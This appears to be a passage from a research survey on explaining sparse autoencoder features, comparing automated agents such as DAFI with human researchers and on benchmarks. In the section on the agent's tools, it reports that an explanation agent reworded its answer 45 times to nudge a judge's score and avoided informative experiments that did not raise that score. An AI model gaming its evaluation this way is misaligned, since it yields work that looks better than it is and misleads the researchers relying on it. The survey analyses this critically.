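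Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each feature two scores based on the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature after the neutral phrase "In my experience," raises the rank and probability of the best-ranked of the 20. A feature at layer 22 of a Gemma 2 model that promotes "hair" scored 0 on input and 0.81 on output. A feature at layer 8 that is active on the word "primary" scored 0.82 on input and almost 0 on output.

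Arad and colleagues then scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and few had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores were mostly high and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern was reversed. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both, so a list of tokens is a poor description of either what activates them or how they affect the output.

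A feature's input and output sides can differ because an SAE learns separate weights for each. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the encoder as reading from the model's activations and the decoder as writing to them. The training loss doesn't require what a feature reads to resemble what it writes.

### Projecting the direction onto the vocabulary

The cheapest way to study a feature's effect is vocabulary projection, which produces the lists of promoted tokens on Neuronpedia. It treats the feature's direction as if it were the model's final activations:

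$$\mathbf{w}_i = \mathbf{W}_U\,\text{Norm}(\mathbf{d}_i).$$

Here $\mathbf{W}_U$ is the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into a score for each token, and Norm is the rescaling the model applies just before this multiplication. The feature promotes the tokens with the largest entries in $\mathbf{w}_i$ and suppresses those with the smallest. Computing $\mathbf{w}_i$ takes one matrix multiplication and no input text.

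Liu and Deng used projection to estimate how many features promote a coherent group of tokens. On average, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed their test, with the highest shares in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from near zero in the early layers to over half in the last. They based the pass marks on typical values in one layer of each model, so these percentages are better for comparing layers than for counting interpretable features. The test also favours tokens that are spelled alike, such as "Trust" and "distrust", so a feature that promotes the names of many holiday resorts would probably fail.

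Features with coherent promoted tokens usually do affect the output as their projections predict. Liu and Deng tested 100 such features per layer, removing each one while the model processed the text that activated it most strongly, and measured the change in the score of its top promoted token. In 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the layer and model, the change was larger than when they removed a comparable feature without coherent tokens.

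Projection skips every layer between the feature and the output, which matters most for features in early layers. Liu and colleagues, who built the agent DAFI, say that the projected tokens in these layers often just repeat the words that activate the feature. *Query Lens*, an ICML 2026 paper, adds the indirect effects that pass through later parts of the model, and finds coherent tokens for some features that are otherwise uninterpretable. Other features may not promote tokens at all. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can change which earlier words the next layer attends to, a precise effect that no token list would reveal.

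### Steering and its strength

Steering measures the effect instead of estimating it. Researchers add the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations for a token at the feature's layer, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The later layers process $\mathbf{h}'$ as usual, so the output reflects how they use the feature. Tan and colleagues define steering the same way in SAEScientist-Bench. Steering also works on images. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a method that amplifies a feature while a model processes a blank white image, then prompts the model to describe the image.

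The hard part is choosing $\alpha$. Arad and colleagues show what happens to two features when the model continues "She saw a":

| Strength | Feature that promotes "hair" | Feature active on "primary" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A woman in the distance, dressed in black | The same sentence |
| Medium | "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess" | A teacher who taught her son |
| High | "hair", over and over | "school", over and over |

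At high strength, the second feature makes the model continue as though the previous word had been "primary". This is a clue to what the feature detects, but explaining the feature as "school" would be misleading.

The useful range of steering strengths is narrow partly because the effect grows exponentially with the strength $\alpha$. If we ignore the later layers and the final rescaling, steering multiplies the odds of token A against token B by $e^{\alpha(w_A - w_B)}$. A feature that doubles the odds at $\alpha = 1$ multiplies them by 1,024 at $\alpha = 10$.

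The range also differs between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) scales every direction to length 1 and compares the strength $\alpha$ with the typical length of the activations. At the layers studied, that length was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B and only 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. A strength of 10 is therefore negligible in Qwen3-1.7B but large in Llama 3.1 8B.

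There is no standard rule for setting the steering strength, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) calls the choice "largely heuristic". Based on a theory of a related kind of steering, it suggests finding the strength at which the text breaks down, then choosing the lower strength that expresses the concept most with an acceptable loss of quality. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses a simpler procedure, starting at a strength of 15 and lowering it by 1 at a time until the model stops repeating itself.

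However, a check for repetition can miss broken output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature whose strongest examples were statements like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about itself contained such a disclaimer. Steering at a strength of 500 reduced this to 34.4%, and the answers took on a contemplative, philosophical tone. The usual repetition check flagged none of these answers as broken, but only 12 of 96 had varied wording and no repeated phrases.

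A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Steering it in the negative direction caused every answer to be written as a collective "we", up from 5.6%, and the text stayed as varied as normal. Someone who steered this feature at only one strength could easily have missed half of what it does. It is unclear how common such features are, since a search through 50 of the Qwen features found no other convincing case.

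A feature's effect can also depend on the text. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed each feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's token scores. They had enough data on 10,632 features that help the model recall which country a city is in. Only 25 of these changed the scores in a consistent direction. Of 239 features selected for tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the text, only three did.

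The copying features still matter. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine of them, the model's accuracy on one task fell from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine randomly chosen similar features left it at 93.6%. A feature that helps to copy "apple" in one text and "car" in another has no fixed list of promoted tokens, but "repeats an earlier word" could describe it well. The consistency test is also strict. It compares changes across the whole vocabulary, so two contexts could share their most promoted words and still look different.

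### Combining input and output descriptions

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested whether evidence about outputs improves explanations. They took about 12,000 SAE features and neurons from four models and gave an explainer, GPT-4o mini, one or more of these:

- texts that activate the feature
- its promoted and suppressed tokens, from vocabulary projection
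- the tokens whose scores change most when the researchers amplify the feature on random passages, a method they call Token Change

The team then tested each explanation in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the explanation passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, a judge saw three sets of steered text, one from the feature and two from random features, and had to pick the set that matched the explanation. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. To compare features fairly, the team chose a steering strength for each feature that changed the next-token probabilities by the same amount.

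Explanations based on activating texts did better on the input test, while those based on output evidence did better on the output test. For one group of Gemma 2 SAE features, explanations based on activating texts alone passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for projection and 55% for Token Change. Combining the two kinds of evidence improved results on both tests. On the input test, adding either projection or Token Change to the activating texts raised the pass rate from about 57% to 67%.

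The gain on the input test is surprising, since promoted tokens aren't direct evidence of what activates a feature. They may help the explainer choose between several readings of the same texts. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the gain could also come from longer descriptions, which give the test writer more chances to include an activating word. Their input test has no near misses to penalise this.

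One of their features is active on sentences about business and competition, and promotes words about war. Either description alone would be misleading, but together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The team compared the input and output descriptions by hand for 100 features that had passed both tests. In 41% the two were similar, in 23% they described different parts of what the feature does, in another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input one, and in 13% they had no clear relation.

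Output evidence also helped with "dead" features, which had never been active in Neuronpedia's text sample. The team wrote test texts for 1,850 of these, using the tokens each feature promotes and suppresses. They activated 576, most of them with a single token at the start of a text. These features had looked dead because the sample lacked the right input. But a lone token is an unusual text, so this doesn't show that the features do anything in ordinary writing.

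### DAFI's three hypotheses and three scores

Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote each description once. DAFI, the September 2026 agent that did well against SAGE on inputs, revises its descriptions of a feature's inputs and outputs and also describes how the two connect. It keeps three hypotheses for each feature. In Liu and colleagues' introductory example, the input hypothesis is that the feature responds to words like "cat" and "kitten", the output hypothesis is that it promotes words like "cute" and "lovely", and the functional hypothesis is that mentions of cats lead the model towards affectionate language.

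Each hypothesis has its own score. The input score is the harmonic mean of activation coverage and boundary rejection. For the output score, DAFI steers the feature in texts that already activate it, normally at the token where it is strongest, and records the 30 tokens whose scores rise most and the 30 whose scores fall most. A language model then decides which of them fit the hypothesis. With $\Delta(v)$ for the change in token $v$'s score, and $a_v = 1$ if the token fits and 0 if not,

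$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{v \in T^+} a_v\,\Delta(v) \;-\; \sum_{v \in T^-} a_v\,|\Delta(v)|}{\sum_{v \in T^+} \Delta(v)},$$

where $T^+$ holds the promoted tokens and $T^-$ the suppressed ones. Suppose steering raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "furry" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1.5. The hypothesis "affectionate words" covers the first two and scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Adjectives for animals" covers all four and scores (6 − 1.5)/6, or 0.75. An earlier version of the score had no penalty for suppressed tokens, and vague hypotheses did too well on it.

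The functional score is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the evidence supports the proposed link. A feature passes overall if coverage and rejection are both at least 0.8, the output score is at least 0.5, and the functional score is at least 4.

### Repairs, short texts and skills

When a score is too low, DAFI reruns only the part that failed, following a set of repair rules:

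| Problem | DAFI's diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Low activation coverage | The test texts lack the real trigger | Narrow the hypothesis to the tokens observed, and write new tests |
| Low boundary rejection | The hypothesis includes neighbouring cases | Add explicit exclusions, and write harder near misses |
| Low output score | The hypothesis misses promoted tokens or includes suppressed ones | Examine more tokens, steer in other texts, or rewrite the hypothesis |
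| Low functional score | The link is wrong or poorly supported | Rewrite it, or steer at another token or strength for more evidence |
| One score rises and another falls | The repair had a side effect | Go back to the best version, and try another kind of repair or stop |

When texts outside an explanation activate the feature, the explanation is usually too narrow, and the natural remedy is to widen it. It is therefore odd to repair a boundary rejection by adding explicit exclusions. These may raise the score mainly because the test writer uses them to choose neighbouring texts.

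DAFI can start from Neuronpedia's examples or collect its own by probing with short texts. To probe a feature, it puts each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in Gemma's vocabulary into a separate short text and records which tokens activate the feature. Probing one feature takes about 0.6 million tokens, including any follow-up, compared with 4.7 million for Neuronpedia's text sample. Probing 100 features took 8.8 million, so the method suits jobs with few features. Input scores were slightly lower with probing (88.5%) than with Neuronpedia's examples (91.4%).

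Testing a feature on short texts can reveal activating inputs that the available examples don't show. One feature's 45 examples on Neuronpedia mostly highlighted the word "the", but probing found that it activates on the Italian words "nel" and "nella" and similar forms in other languages, all meaning roughly "in the". Another feature was inactive on every token in the vocabulary on its own, but when the agent put "Despite" before each token, 39 of them activated it, including "soundness" and "flawless". This kind of search would still miss a feature that depends on a longer passage.

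DAFI's notes on successful repairs, which Liu and colleagues call "skills", also include general advice drawn from repairs that recur. The researchers tested the agent on the same 50 features as its notes accumulated. The share that passed all three criteria rose from 58% at first to 92% after the agent had worked on 120 other features, and the average number of rounds fell from 4.0 to 2.4. In a new model, Qwen3-1.7B, the notes raised the output score from 41.7% to 49.0%. The agent may have partly learned how to pass these particular tests, since the scoring stayed the same throughout.

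### How well DAFI works

Liu and colleagues compared DAFI with SAGE on inputs, with Token Change on outputs, and with the coding agent Claude Code on everything.

| Method | Features | Input score | Output score | Functional score (1–5) | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | not applicable | not applicable | 796,000 |
| Token Change | 100 | not applicable | 27.8% | not applicable | 4,840 |
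| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 | 758,000 |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 2.8 | 3.1 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 | 13.3 million |

DAFI's output score of 66.7% is more than twice Token Change's 27.8%. The gap was largest at layer 0, where DAFI scored 63.7% and Token Change 10.8%. But DAFI used about 157 times as many tokens and revised its answers to raise this score. The original Token Change method amplifies features on random passages, while DAFI's score depends on texts that activate them.

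Claude Code is a fairer comparison, because it ran on the same language model as DAFI and its instructions included the same pass marks. Without a budget limit, it passed all three criteria on 19 of 25 features (76%), compared with 200 of 250 (80%) for DAFI. A general agent can therefore do about as well as DAFI, though at a much higher cost.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether DAFI helps in choosing features to steer, using a separate benchmark. A language model used DAFI's explanations and scores to select features likely to work well. These features did 23.2% better on the benchmark than an unfiltered set, which is some evidence that the explanations and scores together are useful outside the agent's own tests.

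For the functional score, two researchers rated the proposed links for 40 features without seeing the judge's scores or each other's ratings. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the judge's, and they agreed with it on whether a link passed for 95.0% and 92.5% of features. The agreement is close, but both raters co-wrote the paper, and the sample deliberately included low, middle and high scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get. They also rated how plausible each link was, but an explanation can seem plausible to both a person and a language model and still be wrong about what the feature does.

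### When the two ends don't match

Of the 250 features, 215 had input and output explanations that both passed. A language model, with review by the authors, sorted these by how the two ends were related:

| Relation | Share | Active on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: the same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Shift: different but related concepts | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
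| Break: no established link | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The tourism feature has a simple explanation that links its inputs to its effect on the output: when a text is about tourism, the feature makes particular holiday destinations more likely. Both parts are needed. Someone who knew only which tokens it promotes would call it a feature for place names and wrongly expect it to be active on any mention of Malibu. The inputs alone don't show that it leads the model to name destinations.

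The exact shares are less certain. When the two raters sorted the sample of 40 features themselves, they chose the same relation for only 70%. The first two categories are hard to tell apart, since a feature that links trucks with "freight" counts as a shift but one that links construction materials with "mortar" does not. A language model can also find some connection between most pairs of topics. For example, a feature that responds to "alone" and promotes "disgusting" and "cruel" counts as a shift on the grounds that isolation evokes negative feelings. A useful control would pair the inputs of one feature with the outputs of another and measure how often the judge still finds a link.

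It is debatable whether the "progress" feature has been explained. If an explanation only has to predict what the feature does, then it has, because we know which words activate the feature and which words it promotes when amplified, and both descriptions passed their tests. Both are also easy to understand, so the feature is not beyond human comprehension. But we don't know why a feature that responds to the first set of words promotes the second.

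The feature may connect "progress" with British spellings because British writers are more likely to use the word as a verb with an object, as in "we will progress your claim". Nobody has tested this, but if it is right, the feature should be stronger on that sentence than on "we are making progress". The British spellings may instead be a side effect of steering. The feature is at layer 0, so amplifying it affects all the later layers and may have effects that the feature never has at its normal strength. To check, researchers could remove the feature from ordinary sentences that contain "progress" and see whether "whilst" becomes less likely.

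Until someone runs tests like these, it is more accurate to call the feature described than explained. The description is enough to predict or steer the feature, but not to know what the model uses it for. The share of features in this position is probably higher than 7%, because that figure leaves out the 35 for which at least one end failed its test.

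## Agents and human researchers on the same features

Parkhamchuk and Payne have come closest to directly comparing agents and people. In late 2025, as part of the mentored research programme SPAR, they collected one explanation of each of 27 features from interpretability researchers, one from their own agent and one from Delphi.

### The scores on 27 features

The features come from the same SAE as those in the audit of 50 explanations, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers could test sentences and steer the model on Neuronpedia, and the agent had tools for doing much the same. Delphi worked from its usual fixed set of examples and had one attempt. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the explanations for both the agent and Delphi, then judged them along with the researchers' explanations.

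| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 feature |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 features |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 features |

The summary at the top of the post gives the result as "58% vs 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi", but the 58% is the researchers' detection score, while the other two figures are averages over all three scores. On detection, the researchers were 22.9 points behind the agent and 27.1 points behind Delphi. On the average of all three scores, they were 14.0 points behind the agent and 16.2 points behind Delphi.

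Either way, the gap is too consistent to be luck. If the three methods were equally good, each would come first on about nine features, but the researchers came first on only one. The difference between the agent and Delphi is much less clear, since they came first equally often and their average scores differ by only 2.2 points. Their scores were also correlated across the features, with a correlation of 0.81. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this to mean that the two methods converge on a similar style of explanation, but it could also mean that some features are easier to explain with any method.

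The researchers trail by only 1.6 points on the embedding score, the only one of the three that doesn't use Haiku as a judge. This suggests that the researchers described the right sort of text but Haiku applied their descriptions poorly. This evidence is weak because the embedding score is crude and could easily miss real differences in quality.

### Why the researchers scored badly

The individual features are more informative than the averages. For Feature 1, the "so far" case, Delphi's short explanation scored 97.5% on detection, while the researchers' fuller one scored 59%.

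Anyone who applied the fuller explanation correctly would flag every passage that Delphi's explanation covers, plus any that contain "thus far" or "to date". Even if those additions were wrong, they would barely lower the score on ordinary text, which seldom contains either phrase. Nearly all of the 38.5-point difference must therefore come from how Haiku applied the explanation rather than from what the researchers knew about the feature.

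Feature 11 is one of the output-centric features, and the researchers explained it by its effect, writing that it "anticipates the next token being related to applications". This explanation scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the preceding text scored 85.5%. Haiku could apply Delphi's explanation directly, but to use the researchers' explanation it would have had to guess what the model would predict next at each point in a passage and decide whether that guess concerned applications.

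Parkhamchuk and Payne count Delphi's explanation of this feature as wrong. I think it's fairer to call it incomplete, since it picks out the right passages 85.5% of the time and so must capture something about when the feature is active.

 The two explanations answer different questions, and a detection test asks only one of them.

The researchers explained feature 7 as grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. Their explanation scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, both worse than guessing. Reversing all of Haiku's detection answers would have raised that score to 69.5%. Haiku may have judged what counts as "nonstandard" differently from the researchers. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the explanation was accurate when they tested it by hand, but give no figures for that test.

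The researchers and the agent also had different goals. The researchers wrote to meet the audit's criteria, most of which make an explanation longer and harder to apply. The agent could check its detection and fuzzing scores as it worked and revise its explanation to raise them.

This doesn't establish that the researchers' explanations were better. Parkhamchuk and Payne think so, but they set the criteria themselves, and some of the 27 may have been wrong. An explanation that Haiku can't apply is also less useful in any automated system that relies on a model like Haiku. Still, the scores don't support the conclusion that people understood the features less well than the agent did.

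The fuzzing column deserves less weight than the detection column. Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that a rule that only counts highlighted tokens can beat language model judges on Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests. The rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 when given the number of highlights in the false examples, against 0.838 for the judges. Delphi's current tests contain similar cues. A high fuzzing score is therefore weak evidence that anyone has understood the feature. The cues don't explain the researchers' low scores, though, because they were available to Haiku whichever explanation it was given.

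### When people apply the explanations

The obvious remedy is to replace the judge with people, as *SAEExplainer* did for machine-written explanations. Three annotators each read explanations of 50 features. For each feature, they saw two texts with similar meanings, one that activated it strongly and one that didn't activate it at all, and chose the text that fitted the explanation. Guessing would give each annotator about 25 correct answers.

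| Source of the explanation | Average correct, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default (GPT-4o mini) | 31.00 |
| Activation Oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations | 31.67 |
| Neuronpedia with GPT-5 | 37.33 |
| Neuronpedia with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.67 |
| *SAEExplainer* | 43.67 |

People can evidently use a good explanation, and the differences between methods are large enough for them to notice. Neuronpedia's default explanations helped them only a little. But no human expert wrote any of the explanations in this test, so it doesn't measure how useful the 27 researchers' explanations would be.

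In Jin and colleagues' *C²R* study, the annotators who nearly always matched GPT-5-mini's predictions were applying summaries they had written themselves, although they weren't specialists and had only high-school-level English. The large human deficit disappears when people's understanding isn't tested through a language model, at least on features as easy as those. A better test would give the explanations of the 27 features to people who had never seen them, without telling them who or what wrote each one.

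### What the agent did with its tools

Parkhamchuk and Payne designed their agent's tools around the failures they had found in Delphi's explanations.

| Failure | Tools | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | Hypothesis tests, examples from every level of strength, inactive passages for contrast | Find where the feature stops being active |
| Output-centric feature missed | List of promoted tokens, steering | See what the feature does to the output |
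| Factually wrong | Scoring an explanation during the investigation | Show when a hypothesis needs revision |
| Hard to read | Saving and recalling notes | Gather scattered findings into one short explanation |

The agent's designers considered giving it a programming notebook with full access to the SAE, but chose a fixed set of tools because these cost less and left a record that people could follow.

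The tools worked when the agent used them. On features that Delphi had got wrong, the agent corrected the confusion between "on" and television. On feature 20, it dropped Delphi's long list of tokens and noticed a pattern involving paragraph breaks. Its explanations were generally shorter and easier to read than Delphi's. The agent's wrong explanations tended to be too specific, while Delphi's tended to be vague.

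Feature 7 shows what could go wrong. The agent read the feature's data, guessed that it was polysemantic, and ran five rounds of tests on four theories, which is roughly what a careful researcher would do. It then reworded its explanation 45 times without running another experiment, trying to improve its score by 2%.

A gain that small was probably due to chance. Suppose each score came from 100 passages and the explanation's true accuracy was 75%. Chance would move the score by about 4 points from one test to the next, and the best of 45 independent attempts would be more than 9 points too high on average. Reusing the same passages would inflate the best score less, because the judge's answers would change less, but the agent may then only be learning which wording suits those passages.

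The agent's pursuit of high scores also affected which experiments it ran. Parkhamchuk and Payne built the steering tool for output-centric features, which they estimate make up about 15% of the features they examined. The tool searches for a suitable strength by measuring how far steering shifts the model's predictions, and usually settles between 2 and 3 because higher values produce gibberish. The agent seldom used the tool, since knowing what a feature does to the output doesn't raise a detection or fuzzing score.

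Other faults had more to do with managing a long investigation. The agent forgot early findings, spoiled correct explanations, and kept refining bad hypotheses when it should have started again. A stronger model might do better here. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and the Claude Code runs that Liu and colleagues reported a year later did well on tests that include near misses. But a stronger model would still have an incentive to chase the score, and might be better at doing so.

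The comparison therefore tested an agent that was partly optimising for the judge against people who weren't. It also used features that weren't chosen for being hard to interpret, so it has little bearing on whether agents can explain features that people can't.

### Spotting a pattern without describing it

Intruder detection, in which people look for the one passage among five that doesn't activate a feature, needs no judge. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model.

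They were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On the strongest activations they averaged 78%. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%, the range the paper treats as uninterpretable. Two people's scores on a smaller set of 40 features had a correlation of 0.87, even though each person saw only three to five sets of passages per feature.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features in much the same order as people did but mostly found them less interpretable. Paulo and Belrose see this as an encouraging sign that language models aren't finding convoluted patterns that humans can't. If they were, the model should have done well on some features where people did badly.

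These results call for caution, partly because the people tested were the authors, who know SAEs well. They could also remember passages from earlier rounds, while the model started afresh each time, although shuffling the features reduced this advantage. A person saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages for most features, so a score of 65% could easily be off by 12 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also dates from 2024, so we can infer little from the result about what current models can detect, and even less about agents that run experiments.

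The study does help with the 27 features, because it indicates that a detection score is a poor substitute for asking whether people can see the pattern. People's intruder scores correlated at only 0.50 with detection scores for automatic explanations of the same features, and at 0.69 with fuzzing scores. A correlation of 0.50 means that one score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other, though some of the mismatch is noise from the small samples.

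### Sixteen people and two visual features

In a study of image models, a language model outscored people at the same task. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, picked two strongly active SAE features from a model that had processed photographs of birds. One responds to tree branches and the other to water. Of 21 participants, the team kept the 16 who gave a specific explanation of at least one feature.

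Participants first saw five photographs, each divided into 16 squares marked 0, 1 or 2 for the feature's strength, and wrote down what they thought the feature responded to. They then predicted the strength in every square of ten new photographs, half of them chosen at random. Google's Gemma did the same with written captions instead of the photographs. The score was the correlation between predicted and real strengths, as in simulation.

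| Feature | Gemma | Participants' average | Standard deviation among participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

Most participants named the right concept for both features. They did worse on the second task, which required 320 predictions. The survey took 25 minutes on average, so fatigue or boredom may have contributed. The levels were also hard to tell apart. Even someone who knows that a feature responds to water has to guess whether a particular ripple counts as a 1 or a 2.

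The participants varied a lot. Someone one standard deviation above the average would have roughly matched Gemma on branches and beaten it on water. Six of the new photographs contained no activity, and Gemma recognised four of them. Seven of the 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of the six.

Two features are too few for a general comparison. If people and the model were equally good overall, the model would still do better on both of two randomly chosen features a quarter of the time. These two weren't chosen at random, and both represent everyday things that anyone can recognise. Chiaburu and colleagues mainly wanted to check that their automated score agrees with people's performance. Across 14 photographs the correlation was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so this agreement is also uncertain.

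### Three experts with a minute per feature

In the newest study of experts, *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave three interpretability researchers a visual tool for checking automatic explanations of 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. The researchers couldn't run tests, but for each feature they could see 20 passages from all levels of activation strength, explanations by three language models, and nine scores. They judged whether the explanations fitted the passages and, if not, whether the explainers had missed a pattern or there was no coherent pattern to find.

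| Expert's verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanations fit | 41 | 40 | 61 |
| They missed a pattern in the wording or spelling | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| They missed a pattern in the context | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| The feature has no coherent pattern | 16 | 20 | 25 |

In 61 of the 81 failures (about 75%), the experts blamed the feature rather than the explainer. Kim and colleagues conclude that retraining the SAE would address these failures, while better instructions for the explainer would not. The evidence doesn't establish this, because "no coherent pattern" means that a specialist saw none after looking at 20 passages for about a minute. Kim and colleagues also note that polysemantic and output-centric features may need a separate category.

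Two features show that these verdicts are provisional. One expert could find no concept in the examples of feature 582, borrowed the idea "careful examination of records" from the automatic explanations, and then found that several passages didn't fit it. For feature 10361, another expert began with the suggested explanation "missing", found few matches and rejected it. On a second look, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and decided that the explanation was right.

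The experts didn't always agree with each other. On features labelled by more than one expert, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature noisy. The two raters in Liu and colleagues' study of DAFI reached a kappa of 0.83 when they judged whether an agent's account of a feature was plausible. Judging a finished account is probably easier than deciding whether a feature has a pattern at all.

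One of the three experts ignored the automatic scores, another reported that they hardly mattered, and the third consulted them but never changed a verdict because of them. A rule based only on scores would have passed many features that looked patternless to people. One author labelled a reference set more slowly, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, and the rule classed 58% of the noisy features in that set as well explained.

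One expert wanted to type in text and see whether the feature activated, to settle questions that the fixed examples left open. The tool didn't allow this, so the experts faced the same limits as a single-pass explainer. Some of the features they called noisy may follow a rule that they would have found by testing one well-chosen sentence.

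## Agents measured against experts' answers

Comparisons like these are slow because people have to study every feature the agent studies. A faster approach is to give the agent a problem experts have already solved, without showing it their answer, and check whether it reaches the same one. Researchers have tried this with SAE features and with circuits, which are sets of model components that work together on one task.

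### Finding the expert's feature

In each task of SAEScientist-Bench, a benchmark from September 2026, Tan and colleagues gave an agent a concept, such as job postings or the Portuguese language. The agent had to pick the feature that best represents the concept, out of 131,072 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. It could send up to 64 of its own texts at a time to a tool, which returned either the most active features or the activation strengths of features the agent named. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, three of them at two layers. Each of the ten agents attempted every task three times.

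This reverses the task of explaining a feature, since the agent starts with the description, but it requires much the same experimental skill. To find a feature for Portuguese, an agent has to compare Portuguese text with Spanish text and with English text about Portugal, just as it would to check the explanation "Portuguese". Because the concepts are all familiar, the benchmark can't show how agents would handle a feature whose pattern nobody has guessed.

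Each task has an expert reference feature. The one for cats comes from a steering preset on Neuronpedia, and the team selected the others by testing candidates on a small set of texts. An agent's choice gets three scores:

- The rank score measures how strong the feature is compared with the rest of the dictionary on texts about the concept. If its average rank is $r_f$ and the reference feature's is $r_{\text{exp}}$, the score is $100 \times 2r_{\text{exp}}/(r_f + r_{\text{exp}})$.
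- The selectivity score is $100 \times (2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$, or zero if that is negative. The AUROC measures how well the feature separates eight texts that express the concept from eight near misses and four unrelated texts.
- For the steering score, GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears in steered answers. The score is the gain over unsteered answers or answers steered in a random direction, whichever rate higher, as a percentage of the 4 points.

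The overall score is the average of the three. The table shows the reference and five of the ten agents.

| | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
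| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The agents distinguished the concept from the controls nearly as well as the reference did. Part of the remaining gap arises because the team had checked the reference features on the same 20 texts, which the agents never saw.

Agents did much worse on steering, with a best score of 31.47 against 57.75. But they could only measure activations and couldn't test how a candidate steered before submitting it, so an agent with two equally selective features had to guess which would work better. Counting only the highest-scoring of Grok 4.6's three attempts at each task would raise its steering score from 31.47 to 46.00.

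Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a more general reason to expect this. They prove that, for a broad class of cases, evidence about when a feature is active does not determine what happens when someone intervenes on it. They also removed single features and compared the results with two kinds of prediction. Predictions from the model's gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change to the feature, got the direction of the effect right in 91% to 97% of cases where removal had an effect. Predictions from a probe fitted to the activations were right in only 17% to 35%, which is worse than chance. The low steering scores may therefore be due more to the agents' tools than to their skill.

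### Misreading a good experiment

The agents usually found good candidates. Claude Opus 5 saw the reference feature in 57 of its 60 runs but submitted it in 25. In another 27 runs, it tested the feature but chose a different one. Some of those choices were reasonable, but in other cases agents ran the right test and misread the result.

GLM-5.2, for example, searched for a feature about clinical symptoms. It wrote descriptions of headaches and sore throats and compared them with texts about hospital scheduling, the chemistry of a diabetes drug, and a customer whose complaint "started two days after delivery". The tests showed that one candidate responded to anything medical, another did not respond to sore throats, and a third responded more strongly to the customer's complaint than to real symptoms.

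GLM-5.2 also wrote a patient history with no symptoms in it, about a married accountant who does not smoke and has no known drug allergies. Its preferred feature had a strength of 70.25 on this text. The agent treated that as negligible in its report and submitted the feature. The feature apparently responds to the format of a clinical record, and the steering results fit this reading. When the team amplified the feature and asked Gemma to introduce itself in two sentences, Gemma described itself as a 32-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes, then began a list of key findings.

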